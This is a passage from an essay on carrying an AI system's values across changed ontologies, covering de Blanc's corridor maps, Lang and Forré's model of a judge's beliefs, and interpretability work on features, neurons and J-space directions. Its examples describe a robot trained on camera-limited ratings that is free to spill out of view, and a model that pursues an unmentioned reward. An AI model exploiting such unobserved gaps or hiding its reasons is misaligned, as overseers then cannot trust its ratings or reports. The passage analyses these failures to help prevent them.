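To find F, de Blanc introduces a second map, B, from old states to new ones. A good pair of maps lets either model simulate the other. Translating a new state with F, taking an action in the old model, and translating the result back with B should give the same outcome that the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and translating a state should preserve what the agent expects to observe there. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows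 as one becomes a worse predictor of the other. He then searches for the maps that minimize the sum of these divergences.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five locations. De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points, found several different local optima, and reported the best one. The first three columns below show the map and its effect on the agent's goal. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, under which each step to the right was worth one point in the old corridor.

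| New location | Corresponding old location | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if each old step right was worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The original goal carries over as hoped, and the agent walks to the right end. The second goal carries over less well, because the middle steps of the corridor are now worth half as much as the steps at the ends. Suppose the effort of each step subtracts 0.7 points. In the old corridor, an agent at the left end would walk all the way to the right, since each step added more than 0.7 points. In the new one, it gains 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 by taking one step and only 3 − 2.8 = 0.2 by taking all four, so it stops at location 2. If the same three points were spread evenly over the four steps, it would go to the end. The old values don't determine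 which of these is right. A map can therefore preserve the best state and still change how the agent trades that state off against other things.

Translation also loses some information. De Blanc writes that translating a state and then translating it back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends of the corridor, but the middle location of the new corridor comes back as itself only 28% of the time, because the old model has no corresponding state.

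Matching states only by their behaviour has a deeper limitation. Suppose an old model of the diamond vault has one state for a real diamond and another for a perfect copy, and the two look the same to every sensor and respond the same way to every action. Swapping them in the maps leaves the total mismatch unchanged, so the procedure may give the real diamond's value to the copy. This doesn't matter for the corridor, where the agent can see the end it wants to reach, but it does for the things Wentworth worries about, which people value even when they can't observe them.

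De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. He leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors are replaced, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when quantities are continuous. He also recommends studying how people reinterpret their values after learning that the world is different from what they thought.

His formula is already a weighted sum. Each old state is a feature, its value is the weight, and F gives the strength of each old feature in each new state. But with a separate feature for every state, the list of weights is very long and could represent any set of values. A short list of weights on properties would be much easier to carry over, but the properties would then need to be translated.

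### Separating a judge's values from the judge's mistakes

De Blanc mentions an alternative in which designers assign values to some states of a single model and the agent generalises to the rest. This is closer to how developers now train AI systems, with people judging a sample of outputs. But people can misjudge what a capable system has done. Lang and Forré propose modelling what the judge believed about each case, so that a mistaken rating can still provide information about the judge's values.

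They write ξ (the Greek letter xi) for a trajectory, a complete record of what the system did and what happened. Their model has four parts:

- The feature set Ω contains the properties that the judge's values depend on, and ω stands for any one of them.
- The ontology λ assigns each trajectory a number λ(ξ)(ω) for how much of the feature ω it really has.
- The reward object R assigns each feature a number R(ω) for how much it counts.
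- The feature belief function ε assigns each trajectory a number ε(ξ)(ω) for how much of the feature the judge believes it has, given what the judge was able to see.

The true value of a trajectory, which Lang and Forré call its return, and the judge's rating are then

G(ξ) = the sum over ω of λ(ξ)(ω) · R(ω)

rating of ξ = the sum over ω of ε(ξ)(ω) · R(ω)

The first line is the weighted-feature format in different notation, with λ in place of φ and R in place of the weights. The second line uses the same weights, so a wrong rating can only come from a wrong belief. This resembles Dietrich and List's double ontology, where an agent's stable preferences apply to the alternatives as it perceives them. Using the same weights in both lines is a strong assumption, because it leaves out judges who are tired or swayed by something they don't value.

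For example, a robot is supposed to pick up a ball from a table with a full glass on it, while a judge watches through a camera. The judge's values are weights of 2 on "ball grasped" and −3 on "spill".

| What happens | What the judge believes | True value | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot grasps the ball | It grasped the ball | 2 | 2 |
| It grasps the ball and spills the water out of view | It grasped the ball | −1 | 2 |
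| Nothing | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

If developers reward the robot with these ratings, it has no reason to avoid spills that the camera misses. If they know what the judge believed, they can see that the second rating was for a grasp without a spill, so it isn't evidence about whether spills are harmless or bad. The judge never perceives a spill, so any weight s on spills produces the same three ratings, and the ratings don't determine the true value of the second trajectory, which is 2 + s.

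Lang and Forré's ambiguity result describes what remains open in general. Suppose we change each weight R(ω) by some amount D(ω), and the changes cancel out in every rating:

the sum over ω of ε(ξ)(ω) · D(ω) = 0 for every ξ

Such a change adds the sum over ω of λ(ξ)(ω) · D(ω) to the true value of each trajectory ξ, but no feedback from this judge can reveal it. A return function fits the ratings exactly when it equals the true return plus a sum of this kind. In the example, the hidden changes are those that alter only the weight on spills, and they affect the value of every trajectory that contains a spill.

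One more observation can fix this. Suppose the judge sees a trajectory, believes it shows both a grasp and a spill, and rates it −1. Then 2 + s = −1, so s = −3. Developers can now work out that the second trajectory in the table is worth −1, even though the judge rated it 2.

The new trajectory need not contain a real spill. If the judge mistook a shadow on the table for water, the developers can still learn from the rating how much the judge dislikes spills, as long as they know about the mistake. They could even stage such cases. Lang and Forré work through a case of the same type, in which the values are ambiguous because the judge never sees one feature, and then resolve the ambiguity.

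A belief model is complete when no ambiguity remains, so any change to the weights that leaves the ratings the same also leaves all the true values the same. With finitely many features and no restrictions on the weights, this holds exactly when the true features of each trajectory can be obtained by adding and subtracting multiples of what the judge believed about others. In the example, write each trajectory as a pair, with the grasp first and the spill second. The judge's original beliefs were (1, 0) and (0, 0), and no combination of these gives (1, 1). After the new observation, the judge's beliefs include (1, 1), and subtracting (1, 0) gives (0, 1), a spill alone. Subtracting the ratings in the same way gives the value of a spill, −1 − 2 = −3.

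A model can be complete even if the judge is wrong about particular trajectories or some weights have no unique value. In the earlier example, where answers were correct exactly when they cited a textbook, comparisons determined only the sum of the weights on those two properties. That sum is enough if no answer, real or believed, ever has one property without the other. But if some real answers have only one of the properties and the judge never believes that an answer does, the model is incomplete.

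Inferring weights is difficult in practice because developers have to know what the judge believed. Suppose the judge was only 50% sure of the spill. The rating would be 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and developers who knew about the doubt would still infer a weight of −3. If they assumed that the judge was certain, they would infer −1.5. Low probabilities also magnify errors in the rating. If the judge gives the spill a 5% chance, an error of 0.1 in the rating shifts the inferred weight by 2, so a model that is complete in theory can still give unreliable weights.

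### Covering the judge's values with other features

Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement that developers know the judge's features and beliefs exactly. Suppose developers have a different model with its own feature set Ω′, ontology λ′ and belief function ε′. This model covers the judge's model if, whatever weights the judge has, some weights R′ on the new features reproduce both the true values and the ratings. The covering theorem is that if the new model is complete and covers the judge's, then any weights on its features that fit all the ratings give the correct value for every trajectory.

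Covering guarantees that at least one set of weights fits the ratings and gives the right values. Any other set that fits the ratings differs from it by a change that doesn't affect any rating, and completeness means that such a change doesn't affect the values either. So developers can use any weights that fit the ratings, without recovering the judge's own concepts.

Meeting one of the two conditions can make the other harder to meet. A longer list of features can reproduce more judges' values, but it also has more weights for the ratings to determine. Adding the feature "the robot damaged the underside of the table", for example, could help reproduce the values of a judge who cares about furniture. But if the camera never shows the underside, the ratings can't determine the new weight, and the model is no longer complete.

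Linear ontology translation gives a way to check for covering. Suppose each of the judge's features is a weighted sum of the system's features, with constant coefficients C(ω, ω′):

λ(ξ)(ω) = the sum over ω′ of C(ω, ω′) · λ′(ξ)(ω′)

If the same coefficients also turn the beliefs ε′ into ε, then the system's features cover the judge's. Substituting this formula into the return shows what the new weights are:

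R′(ω′) = the sum over ω of C(ω, ω′) · R(ω)

Suppose the robot has no feature for "ball grasped" but has features for "ball held by the fingertips", "ball held against the palm" and "spill". The robot can't hold the ball both ways at once, so "grasped" is the sum of the first two. The judge's weights of 2 on "grasped" and −3 on "spill" then become (2, 2, −3). A fingertip grasp with a spill has the system features (1, 0, 1), and its value is 2 + 0 − 3 = −1, as before.

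De Blanc's map is a translation of this type, with coefficients given by his F. De Blanc finds F first and uses it to calculate the new values from the old ones, while Lang and Forré's covering theorem lets developers fit the new weights directly to the ratings without finding the coefficients.

This convenience has a drawback when the system makes distinctions that the judge ignores. If the judge saw only fingertip grasps, the ratings don't determine the weight on palm grasps. A standard fitting method that penalizes large weights would set it to 0, and the robot would assign no value to holding the ball against its palm. The judge would be equally happy with either grasp, but the developers would have to know the translation or show the judge a palm grasp to find that out.

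### Concepts that are not sums

Suppose that the robot has features for "fingers closed" and "ball between the fingers", and the ball is grasped only when both are present. Let a be the weight on the first feature and b the weight on the second. Fingers closed on empty air are worth nothing to the judge, so a = 0. A ball resting between open fingers is also worth nothing, so b = 0. But a grasp is worth 2, which requires a + b = 2, so no weights on the two features can match the judge's values in all three cases.

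Even the best-fitting weights can lead to bad behaviour. If the four combinations of features are equally common and developers minimise the squared error, each feature gets a weight of 2/3. A grasp is then worth about 1.33 and either feature alone 0.67. Suppose closing the fingers takes 0.1 units of effort and moving the hand around the ball takes 1. After subtracting effort, the fitted weights give grasping a value of 1.33 − 1.1 = 0.23 and closing the fingers on air a value of 0.67 − 0.1 = 0.57, so the robot closes its fingers on air. Under the judge's values, grasping is worth 0.9 and closing the fingers on air is worth −0.1.

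A perfect fit can also be misleading. If the robot closed its fingers during training only when the ball was between them, "fingers closed" would always coincide with "grasped", and weights of 2 and 0 would fit every case. The translation would be linear over those trajectories but would fail when the robot closed its hand on nothing. Whether a translation is linear depends on the range of cases as well as the concepts, so developers who have tested it in one range can't assume that it holds in another.

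Uncertain beliefs cause a further problem. Suppose that, after seeing a blurry image, the judge thinks the robot has either grasped the ball or done nothing, with equal probability. The judge gives 50% to "fingers closed" and 50% to "ball between the fingers", and the rating is 1. After seeing another image, the judge is sure that exactly one of the two features is present, but thinks each is equally likely. Each feature still gets 50%, but the judge is now sure that there was no grasp, and the rating is 0. The probabilities of the separate features therefore don't determine the rating, because they are the same in both cases.

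Adding a feature for the combination solves all of this, as it did for the cakes, if the developers can also tell how strongly the judge believes in the combination. They can't add one for every combination, though, because a list of 65,536 features, the length Zhang and colleagues used in their reward model, has about 2.1 billion pairs. Fitting a more flexible function instead of a weighted sum avoids the long list but requires more evidence. With a weighted sum, the ratings for "fingers closed" and "ball between the fingers" determine the rating for both together, but if any function is possible, the judge has to rate that case too.

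Whether weights on a concept carry over depends on whether the concept is linear in the network's features, not on how complex it is. Recognising a grasp from raw pixels takes a long and highly nonlinear computation, but if the network already stores the result as a feature, a single weight is enough. A concept as simple as "both of these features are present" can fail if the network never represents it separately. Later layers can combine the features of earlier ones, so the same concept may be linear in one layer and not in another.

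For finitely many features and unrestricted weights, this limit applies to covering in general. If a judge cared only about grasping, any system weights that reproduced the judge's values would express "grasped" as a weighted sum of the system's features. So if a concept can't be written as such a sum, the features don't cover it.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents doesn't remove the limit, because it guarantees that one agent's variable is a function of the other's, but not that the function is linear. In one of their examples, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times without knowing its chance of landing heads, and notes which side came up more often. A second batch of 1,000 flips would almost always have the same majority. They calculate that the coin's chance of heads determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, where a fair coin flip has 1 bit. But the majority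 changes abruptly from tails to heads as the chance passes one half. Someone who values a majority of heads would value coins with a 60% and a 90% chance almost equally, and a coin with a 40% chance at almost nothing. No constant weight on the chance of heads reproduces those values.

### Using a foundation model's features

Nobody has a full list of the features in a human judge's mind. Lang and Forré propose using the internal features of a foundation model, a large, general-purpose network trained on broad data. Such a network has learned from a great deal of human writing, so its features may cover the judge's concepts.

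Under the proposal, developers record a foundation model's internal features twice for each trajectory. First, they adapt the model to mimic the judge's beliefs, perhaps by giving it only what the judge saw and prompting it to take the judge's point of view. They record the resulting features as ε′ and fit weights to them so that the weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings. Then they record the features again when the model represents what really happened, as λ′. Applying the same weights to λ′ gives a value that they can use to train the AI system.

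In the hidden-spill case, the adapted model should represent a grasp and no spill, which explains the rating of 2. The model with full information should represent both, so weights of 2 on the grasp and −3 on the spill give −1 without the judge having to find out about the spill.

Christiano and colleagues want to avoid a human simulator, but Lang and Forré want a model of what the judge believes, because it lets developers explain the ratings without treating them as true. Lang and Forré's approach works only if the fitted weights apply to the same things in both readings.

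In the journal version of their paper, Lang and Forré still call this a preliminary proposal, and its main assumptions remain untested. One assumption is that a foundation model's features cover the judge's concepts linearly. Research on sparse autoencoders gives some reason to expect this for many concepts, but the theorem requires it for every concept that has weight in the judge's values, across every trajectory the developers want to evaluate.

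Another is that a model can represent a judge's false beliefs in a form that developers can read. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, studied how language models keep a belief apart from the facts. When a model reads that Anna believes a red cup is blue, it answers "blue" about Anna's belief and "red" about the cup. They found that the model separates belief from reality when a question arrives, by selecting which stored value to use. The stored "blue" has no label marking it as Anna's belief.

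This is partly good news for Lang and Forré, since the same weights can apply to beliefs and facts only if the model represents both in the same way. But it also means that a developer who reads the features at the wrong point in the text might find both colours and no sign of which one Anna believes is correct. Adapting a model to a judge would have to change what the model selects. An expert's mistaken view of a long piece of work is also far more complex than a short sentence about a cup.

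The third untested assumption is completeness. A long list of features could require tens of thousands of suitably varied ratings, unless developers can assume that most weights are zero. Even a few features can be hard to weight if they are closely related. Suppose the foundation model has one feature for "spill" and another for "spill visible on camera". The judge believes there was a spill only when one seemed visible, so the two features always occur together in the judge's beliefs. Developers can then learn from the ratings only that the two weights add up to −3. If the whole −3 goes to the visible kind, a hidden spill carries no penalty and the robot is free to spill out of view, exactly as if the developers had trained it on the raw ratings. If the weight is split equally, a grasp with a hidden spill is worth 0.5 when it should be worth −1. To separate the two features, developers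 would need a case where the judge believes in a spill that the camera doesn't show, for example after hearing a glass tip over and water run onto the floor. A rating of −1 for that trajectory would put the whole weight on "spill".

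## Evidence on whether a network's concepts can be listed

Lang and Forré's proposal fits weights to the internal features of a foundation model, so it needs a list of those features. Researchers have tried for several years to write such lists for real networks. They can often find an individual concept, but different methods divide the same network into different features.

### Concepts as directions

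A language model's activation at each layer is a vector, an ordered list of several thousand numbers. A direction is a fixed vector of the same length, and the usual hypothesis is that an activation is roughly a sum of the directions for the concepts present:

activation = φ1·d1 + φ2·d2 + ... + φn·dn

Here d1 is the direction for the first concept and φ1 is its strength in the text. Replacing each direction with a weight gives the weighted-feature format.

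Networks seem to have more concepts than dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, they represent these concepts with directions that are nearly at right angles, which causes little interference as long as few concepts are present at once. Suppose the directions for flattery and enthusiasm overlap by 0.1. An enthusiastic answer with no flattery then gets a reading of 0.1 along the flattery direction, and a weight of −2 on flattery wrongly lowers its score by 0.2. A sparse autoencoder suppresses many of these small readings because it keeps most entries at zero.

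When there are more directions than dimensions, the same activation can equal many different sums of directions. A point one mile east and one mile north of a town is also 1.41 miles northeast of it. An autoencoder with entries for all three directions would represent the point as "northeast", because that takes one active entry instead of two, even if nothing in the network uses northeast as a unit.

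A point one unit east and one unit north can also be described as about 1.41 units northeast. If east and north each have a weight of 1, the point is worth 2, and the two descriptions agree only if northeast has a weight of about 1.41. More generally, every exact description gives the same total if there is one vector v such that each concept's weight is wi = v·di, where di is the concept's direction and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Total value is then v·activation, so value is itself a direction, and the list of concepts only helps to explain it. If the weights don't fit this pattern, two researchers with different lists can calculate different values for the same text.

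An early success came in 2024 with *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers held it far above its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another responded to sycophantic praise, and turning it up made the model effusively praise a user who claimed to have invented the saying "stop and smell the roses". A developer who wanted to put a weight of −2 on flattery could reasonably have started with that entry.

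However, a list with good entries can still be incomplete. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, roughly extrapolated how much worse a model predicts when a layer's activations are replaced with a reconstruction from the autoencoders of the time. Its predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. He also warned that a list could miss half of a model's features, or even nine tenths, and raise the prediction error only slightly. So a feature with a large weight could be missing even when the error is low.

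### Different lists for the same network

Templeton and colleagues' shortest list had one entry for San Francisco, the middle list had two, and the longest had eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting. It causes little trouble for a weight someone has already chosen, since a weight of 2 on San Francisco can become a weight of 2 on whichever of the eleven entries is active. But it makes the weights harder to learn, because the same evidence has to determine eleven numbers instead of one.

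In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer lists approach a complete set of basic features. They moved entries from a longer list into a shorter one. Some could replace an existing entry, but others improved the reconstruction, so the shorter list had been missing something. They then trained another autoencoder on the directions of the entries and found that many were compounds. An entry for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". There is no obvious length at which to stop, because short lists leave things out and long ones contain compounds. If a system values scientists, a developer with the longer list also has to remember to give Einstein's entry a share of that weight.

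This is easy to overlook because the general entry can be inactive when a specific one is active. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and demonstrated it with spelling in *A is for Absorption* (2024). An entry that seemed to mean "starts with S" was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". The autoencoder had a separate entry for "short", and its direction already included the direction for starting with S. Because "short" always starts with S, combining the two uses one fewer active entry, which the training encourages. The researchers found absorption across hundreds of autoencoders, and changing the length of the list or the number of active entries didn't eliminate it.

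The same thing could happen with flattery. If one entry means "flattery" and another means "praises the user's poem whatever its quality", the poem entry may absorb the general one. A weight of −2 on "flattery" would then not penalise flattery about poems, and a system that optimised the sum would have an incentive to discover this gap. Calculating each weight from the entry's direction, as v·d, would automatically give the poem entry its share of the penalty, whereas assigning weights by reading the entries' names would not.

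Lists can differ even when their length and training data are the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose changed only the random seed, the number that sets an autoencoder's starting point. When autoencoders with 131,000 features each were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared across seeds. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent than the newer one. They concluded that such a list is a useful way to divide up activations rather than an inventory of what the model really uses.

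Suppose a developer trains a new autoencoder after each update to a model and finds that the entry with the largest weight has disappeared. The model may have changed, or the autoencoder's random seed may have produced a different list. Keeping the old autoencoder avoids this confusion, but it may fit the updated model badly. The developer could also translate the old weights into weights on the new entries, as with Lang and Forré's coefficients. Both approaches require the reconstruction to keep whatever the weights depend on, but the entries need not be the network's true units.

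### When one list isn't enough

Better training might make the lists agree, but Bushnaq argues that a model's features needn't form a single list of this kind. Suppose a language model has features for a thousand animals, all within a fifty-dimensional part of its activation space. Those dimensions correspond to attributes such as furriness and size, so each animal is also a particular combination of attributes. Some of the model's circuits, the small groups of parts that each carry out a step of its computation, use the animal features, for instance to look up facts about elephants. Others use the attributes, such as to work out that a furry animal in the room may bother people with allergies. The model also uses its size attribute for houses and economies.

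Both sets of features belong to the model's ontology, but a list whose entries must add up to the activation can't contain both at their proper strengths. Suppose the direction for "cat" is 0.8 of furriness plus 0.2 of size. The activation of a text about a cat then equals one unit of "cat", and it also equals 0.8 units of furriness plus 0.2 of size, so counting all three gives twice the activation. Halving every strength would correct the sum, but it would put "cat" at 0.5 in a text entirely about a cat, while the circuits that look up facts about cats read it as 1.

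If the list contains only animals, the allergy circuit looks like a thousand small connections. Listing only attributes means that each fact about cats needs fifty connections.

The argument is a stronger objection to sparse autoencoders than to the weighted-feature format. Values have to add up to a total value, not to the activation, so a system can have separate weights on cats and furriness. Finding those weights is harder. On a list of animals, a weight of −1 on furriness becomes a thousand weights, such as −0.8 on cats, and none of them applies to furry slippers. On a list of fifty attributes, no weights can make a cat worth 1 and every other animal worth 0 if the other animals, taken together, vary in all fifty attributes. A list with both animals and attributes can express either value, but telling whether the weight is on furriness or on each of the furry animals takes texts about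 other furry things, such as slippers, because texts about animals fit both.

Bushnaq made up the example, and his view that such cases are common is a guess. He suggests starting with the circuits by dividing the network's parameters into simple pieces and inferring the features from the directions that each piece reads and writes. A feature found this way would come with a record of what the network does with it, which is more useful for attaching a weight than a good reconstruction.

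### Whether neurons are already readable

A network's neurons also form a ready-made list. In a language model, a neuron computes one number from the current activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the activation. The network's design and training determine how many neurons it has and what each one does, so nobody has to choose a length or a seed for the list.

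Most researchers gave up on neurons because many of them seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, fired for cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, an Anthropic study scored the median neuron of a small language model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, including himself, had misread this evidence. The cat-and-car neuron turned out to respond to a V shape common to both, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review report in *Media Monitor* (2026).

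Part of Cammarata's case concerns InceptionV1, the image model in which he and others first studied such neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. When he retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, 99–100% of them were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions used coarser concepts rather than mixing unrelated ones, such as a single neuron for cars where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

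For language models, he reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that count a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. He estimates that about 90% of these outputs have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He attributes most of the apparent mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows new branches during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. If someone had attached a weight to this neuron early in training, the weight would later have applied to a phrase they hadn't considered.

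A neuron's meaning can also vary with how active it is. When Cammarata's Titanic neuron is strongly active, the text is about the Titanic, but when it is weakly active, the text can also be about other voyages or steam engines. If φ is the neuron's output and the Titanic has a weight of 10, a text about steam engines that activates the neuron at a tenth of full strength scores 1 point. Ignoring weak activity would fix this but requires someone to choose a cutoff, and Cammarata notes that his own percentages depend on such choices.

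He presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and some researchers were unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Rejecting superposition also doesn't establish that neurons are the right units. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to several concepts even when the network has room to represent them separately. For example, two concepts may have directions at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two neurons, so that each neuron responds to both concepts.

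A month later, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token (a word or a piece of one) through a few of its many subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those subnetworks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or dominant role, though some had several unrelated ones. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the comparison passages were random text.

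This test is fairly easy because it uses random text. A neuron could pass it without distinguishing flattery from sincere praise, which a useful feature for flattery must do. Tigges and colleagues' agents also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text, which is good evidence for the descriptions. But a system that maximised a weight on one of these neurons would have the same incentive to produce extreme cases, and people would have checked the neuron's meaning only in ordinary ones. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes the related point that people want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations, so the choice of test prompts matters a great deal.

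The sparsity figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in error to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A larger model's neurons may therefore be more specialised while the model is still harder to describe, because more neurons contribute to each step.

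Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the activation instead of what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B added "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, though an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John. This neuron has two meanings if judged by what it detects and one if judged by what it adds, so a weight on it would cover gospels and password cracking in the first case and a name in the second.

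A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. They usually did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is a reason to doubt that the best φ for an abstract property like harm is a single neuron. A trained classifier can combine many neurons, which brings back the problem of choosing a direction.

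Neurons do have one clear advantage for stability. Each neuron stays in the same place after further training, so researchers can compare it directly with its earlier version. Shone and Dunlap did this for models trained to have hidden or undesirable behaviours, and concluded that the new training reused functions the neurons already had. If this is generally true, a weight on a neuron is more likely to keep its meaning through such training than a weight on an entry in a list that has to be remade. This advantage is lost when developers replace the model with one trained from scratch, because the new model's neurons don't correspond to the old ones in this way.

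### Descriptions in ordinary language

Other researchers describe each activation in text instead of fitting it to a fixed list. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to recover the activation from the text alone. The training aims to bring the recovered activation closer to the original. The recovered activations account for 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

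A description can express "praise meant to distract from an error" even if no list has an entry for it. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number, with a note that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the description of its activations. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is evidence that the description captured something that affected the choice.

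But the descriptions also contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Each description is also a random sample, so the same activation can produce different descriptions.

A weight has to multiply a number, so a written description can't be weighted directly, but another model could read it and score it for flattery. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar to detect whether Claude suspected it was being tested, and their grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. The meaning of φ would then depend on both the model that writes the description and the one that scores it, much as it depends on the judge when developers use a rubric. Retraining either model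 could change φ even if the system stayed the same.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes a method that takes its list of concepts from the model's vocabulary. For each token, the researchers worked out how a small change in an activation affects the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later. They averaged this over a thousand prompts to get a direction for the token. Each direction is therefore named by its token, but the method has to be extended to cover concepts that take several tokens to express.

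There are more of these directions than dimensions, so the problem of multiple descriptions remains. The researchers deal with it by limiting how many directions can be active at once, usually to no more than 25. They call the set of activations that these combinations can produce the J-space. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but it has a large effect on the model's reports.

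In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Replacing the direction for the model's choice with the direction for another item, such as "soccer" with "rugby", put the new item among the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. A fuller vector for each concept was also split into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part made up 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder worked in 5%. The share of an activation that a list reconstructs is therefore a poor guide to whether the list contains the features that matter for a given behaviour.

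The J-space doesn't contain everything that affects behaviour, though. When the model continued a past-tense passage, it used the right tense even though "past" wasn't among the active directions. When the researchers instead asked when the events took place, "past" became active while the model was reading the same passage. So a reading of zero can mean that the model is using a property without being ready to put it into words. An assistant that habitually flatters might show no active "flattery" direction until someone asks about it. This isn't quite what Dietrich and List mean by a change in salience, since the tense affected the model's output in both cases.

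In another experiment, closer to values, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active in the J-space. Removing them undid most of the improvement. These concepts evidently influenced the model's behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show how much honesty counts relative to anything else, or whether that tradeoff is the same across situations.

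The directions also depend on the method. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, had revised the method to sort activations into clusters, treat each cluster separately, and mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The revised method more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Anyone who had attached weights to the July directions would have to work out the weights again, even though the model hadn't changed.

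### Working without a complete list

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, the team had turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, and to describing models at several levels of abstraction. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change by Google DeepMind's team.

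Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour and the growing ability of models to solve problems without writing out their reasoning. These reasons concern urgency and don't imply that a full decomposition is impossible. Cammarata's essay, published less than two months earlier, is more optimistic about understanding networks than most of the field had been for years.

Much of what developers want from the weighted-feature format doesn't need a full decomposition. To test whether flattery affects an assistant's choices, they need a reliable way to measure and change the network's concept of flattery, which a probe, a neuron or a J-space direction might provide. It is much harder to show that the assistant cares only about correctness, flattery and brevity. None of these methods can yet show that such a list is complete, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the damage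 came from an unlisted attribute.

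## Experiments with rewards built from a model's internal features

Reward models are a natural place to try the weighted-feature format, because an ordinary one already computes its reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in its last activation, using learned weights. Nobody can say what the individual numbers mean, so several groups have tried to replace them with named features.

### From 19 ratings to 65,536 features

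*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts 19 separate ratings for an answer. The ratings were named in advance and include helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second, small network takes the prompt as input and gives each rating a weight that is never negative, and the weights add up to 1. Safety can therefore get a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and a very small one when it asks for help with maths.

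ArmoRM applies the same weights to any two answers to the same prompt, so within a prompt its reward is an ordinary weighted sum. The weights can change between prompts, so a reader has to know the prompt to know which weights apply. This resembles Dietrich and List's salience, except that a property can become more or less important instead of only switching on and off.

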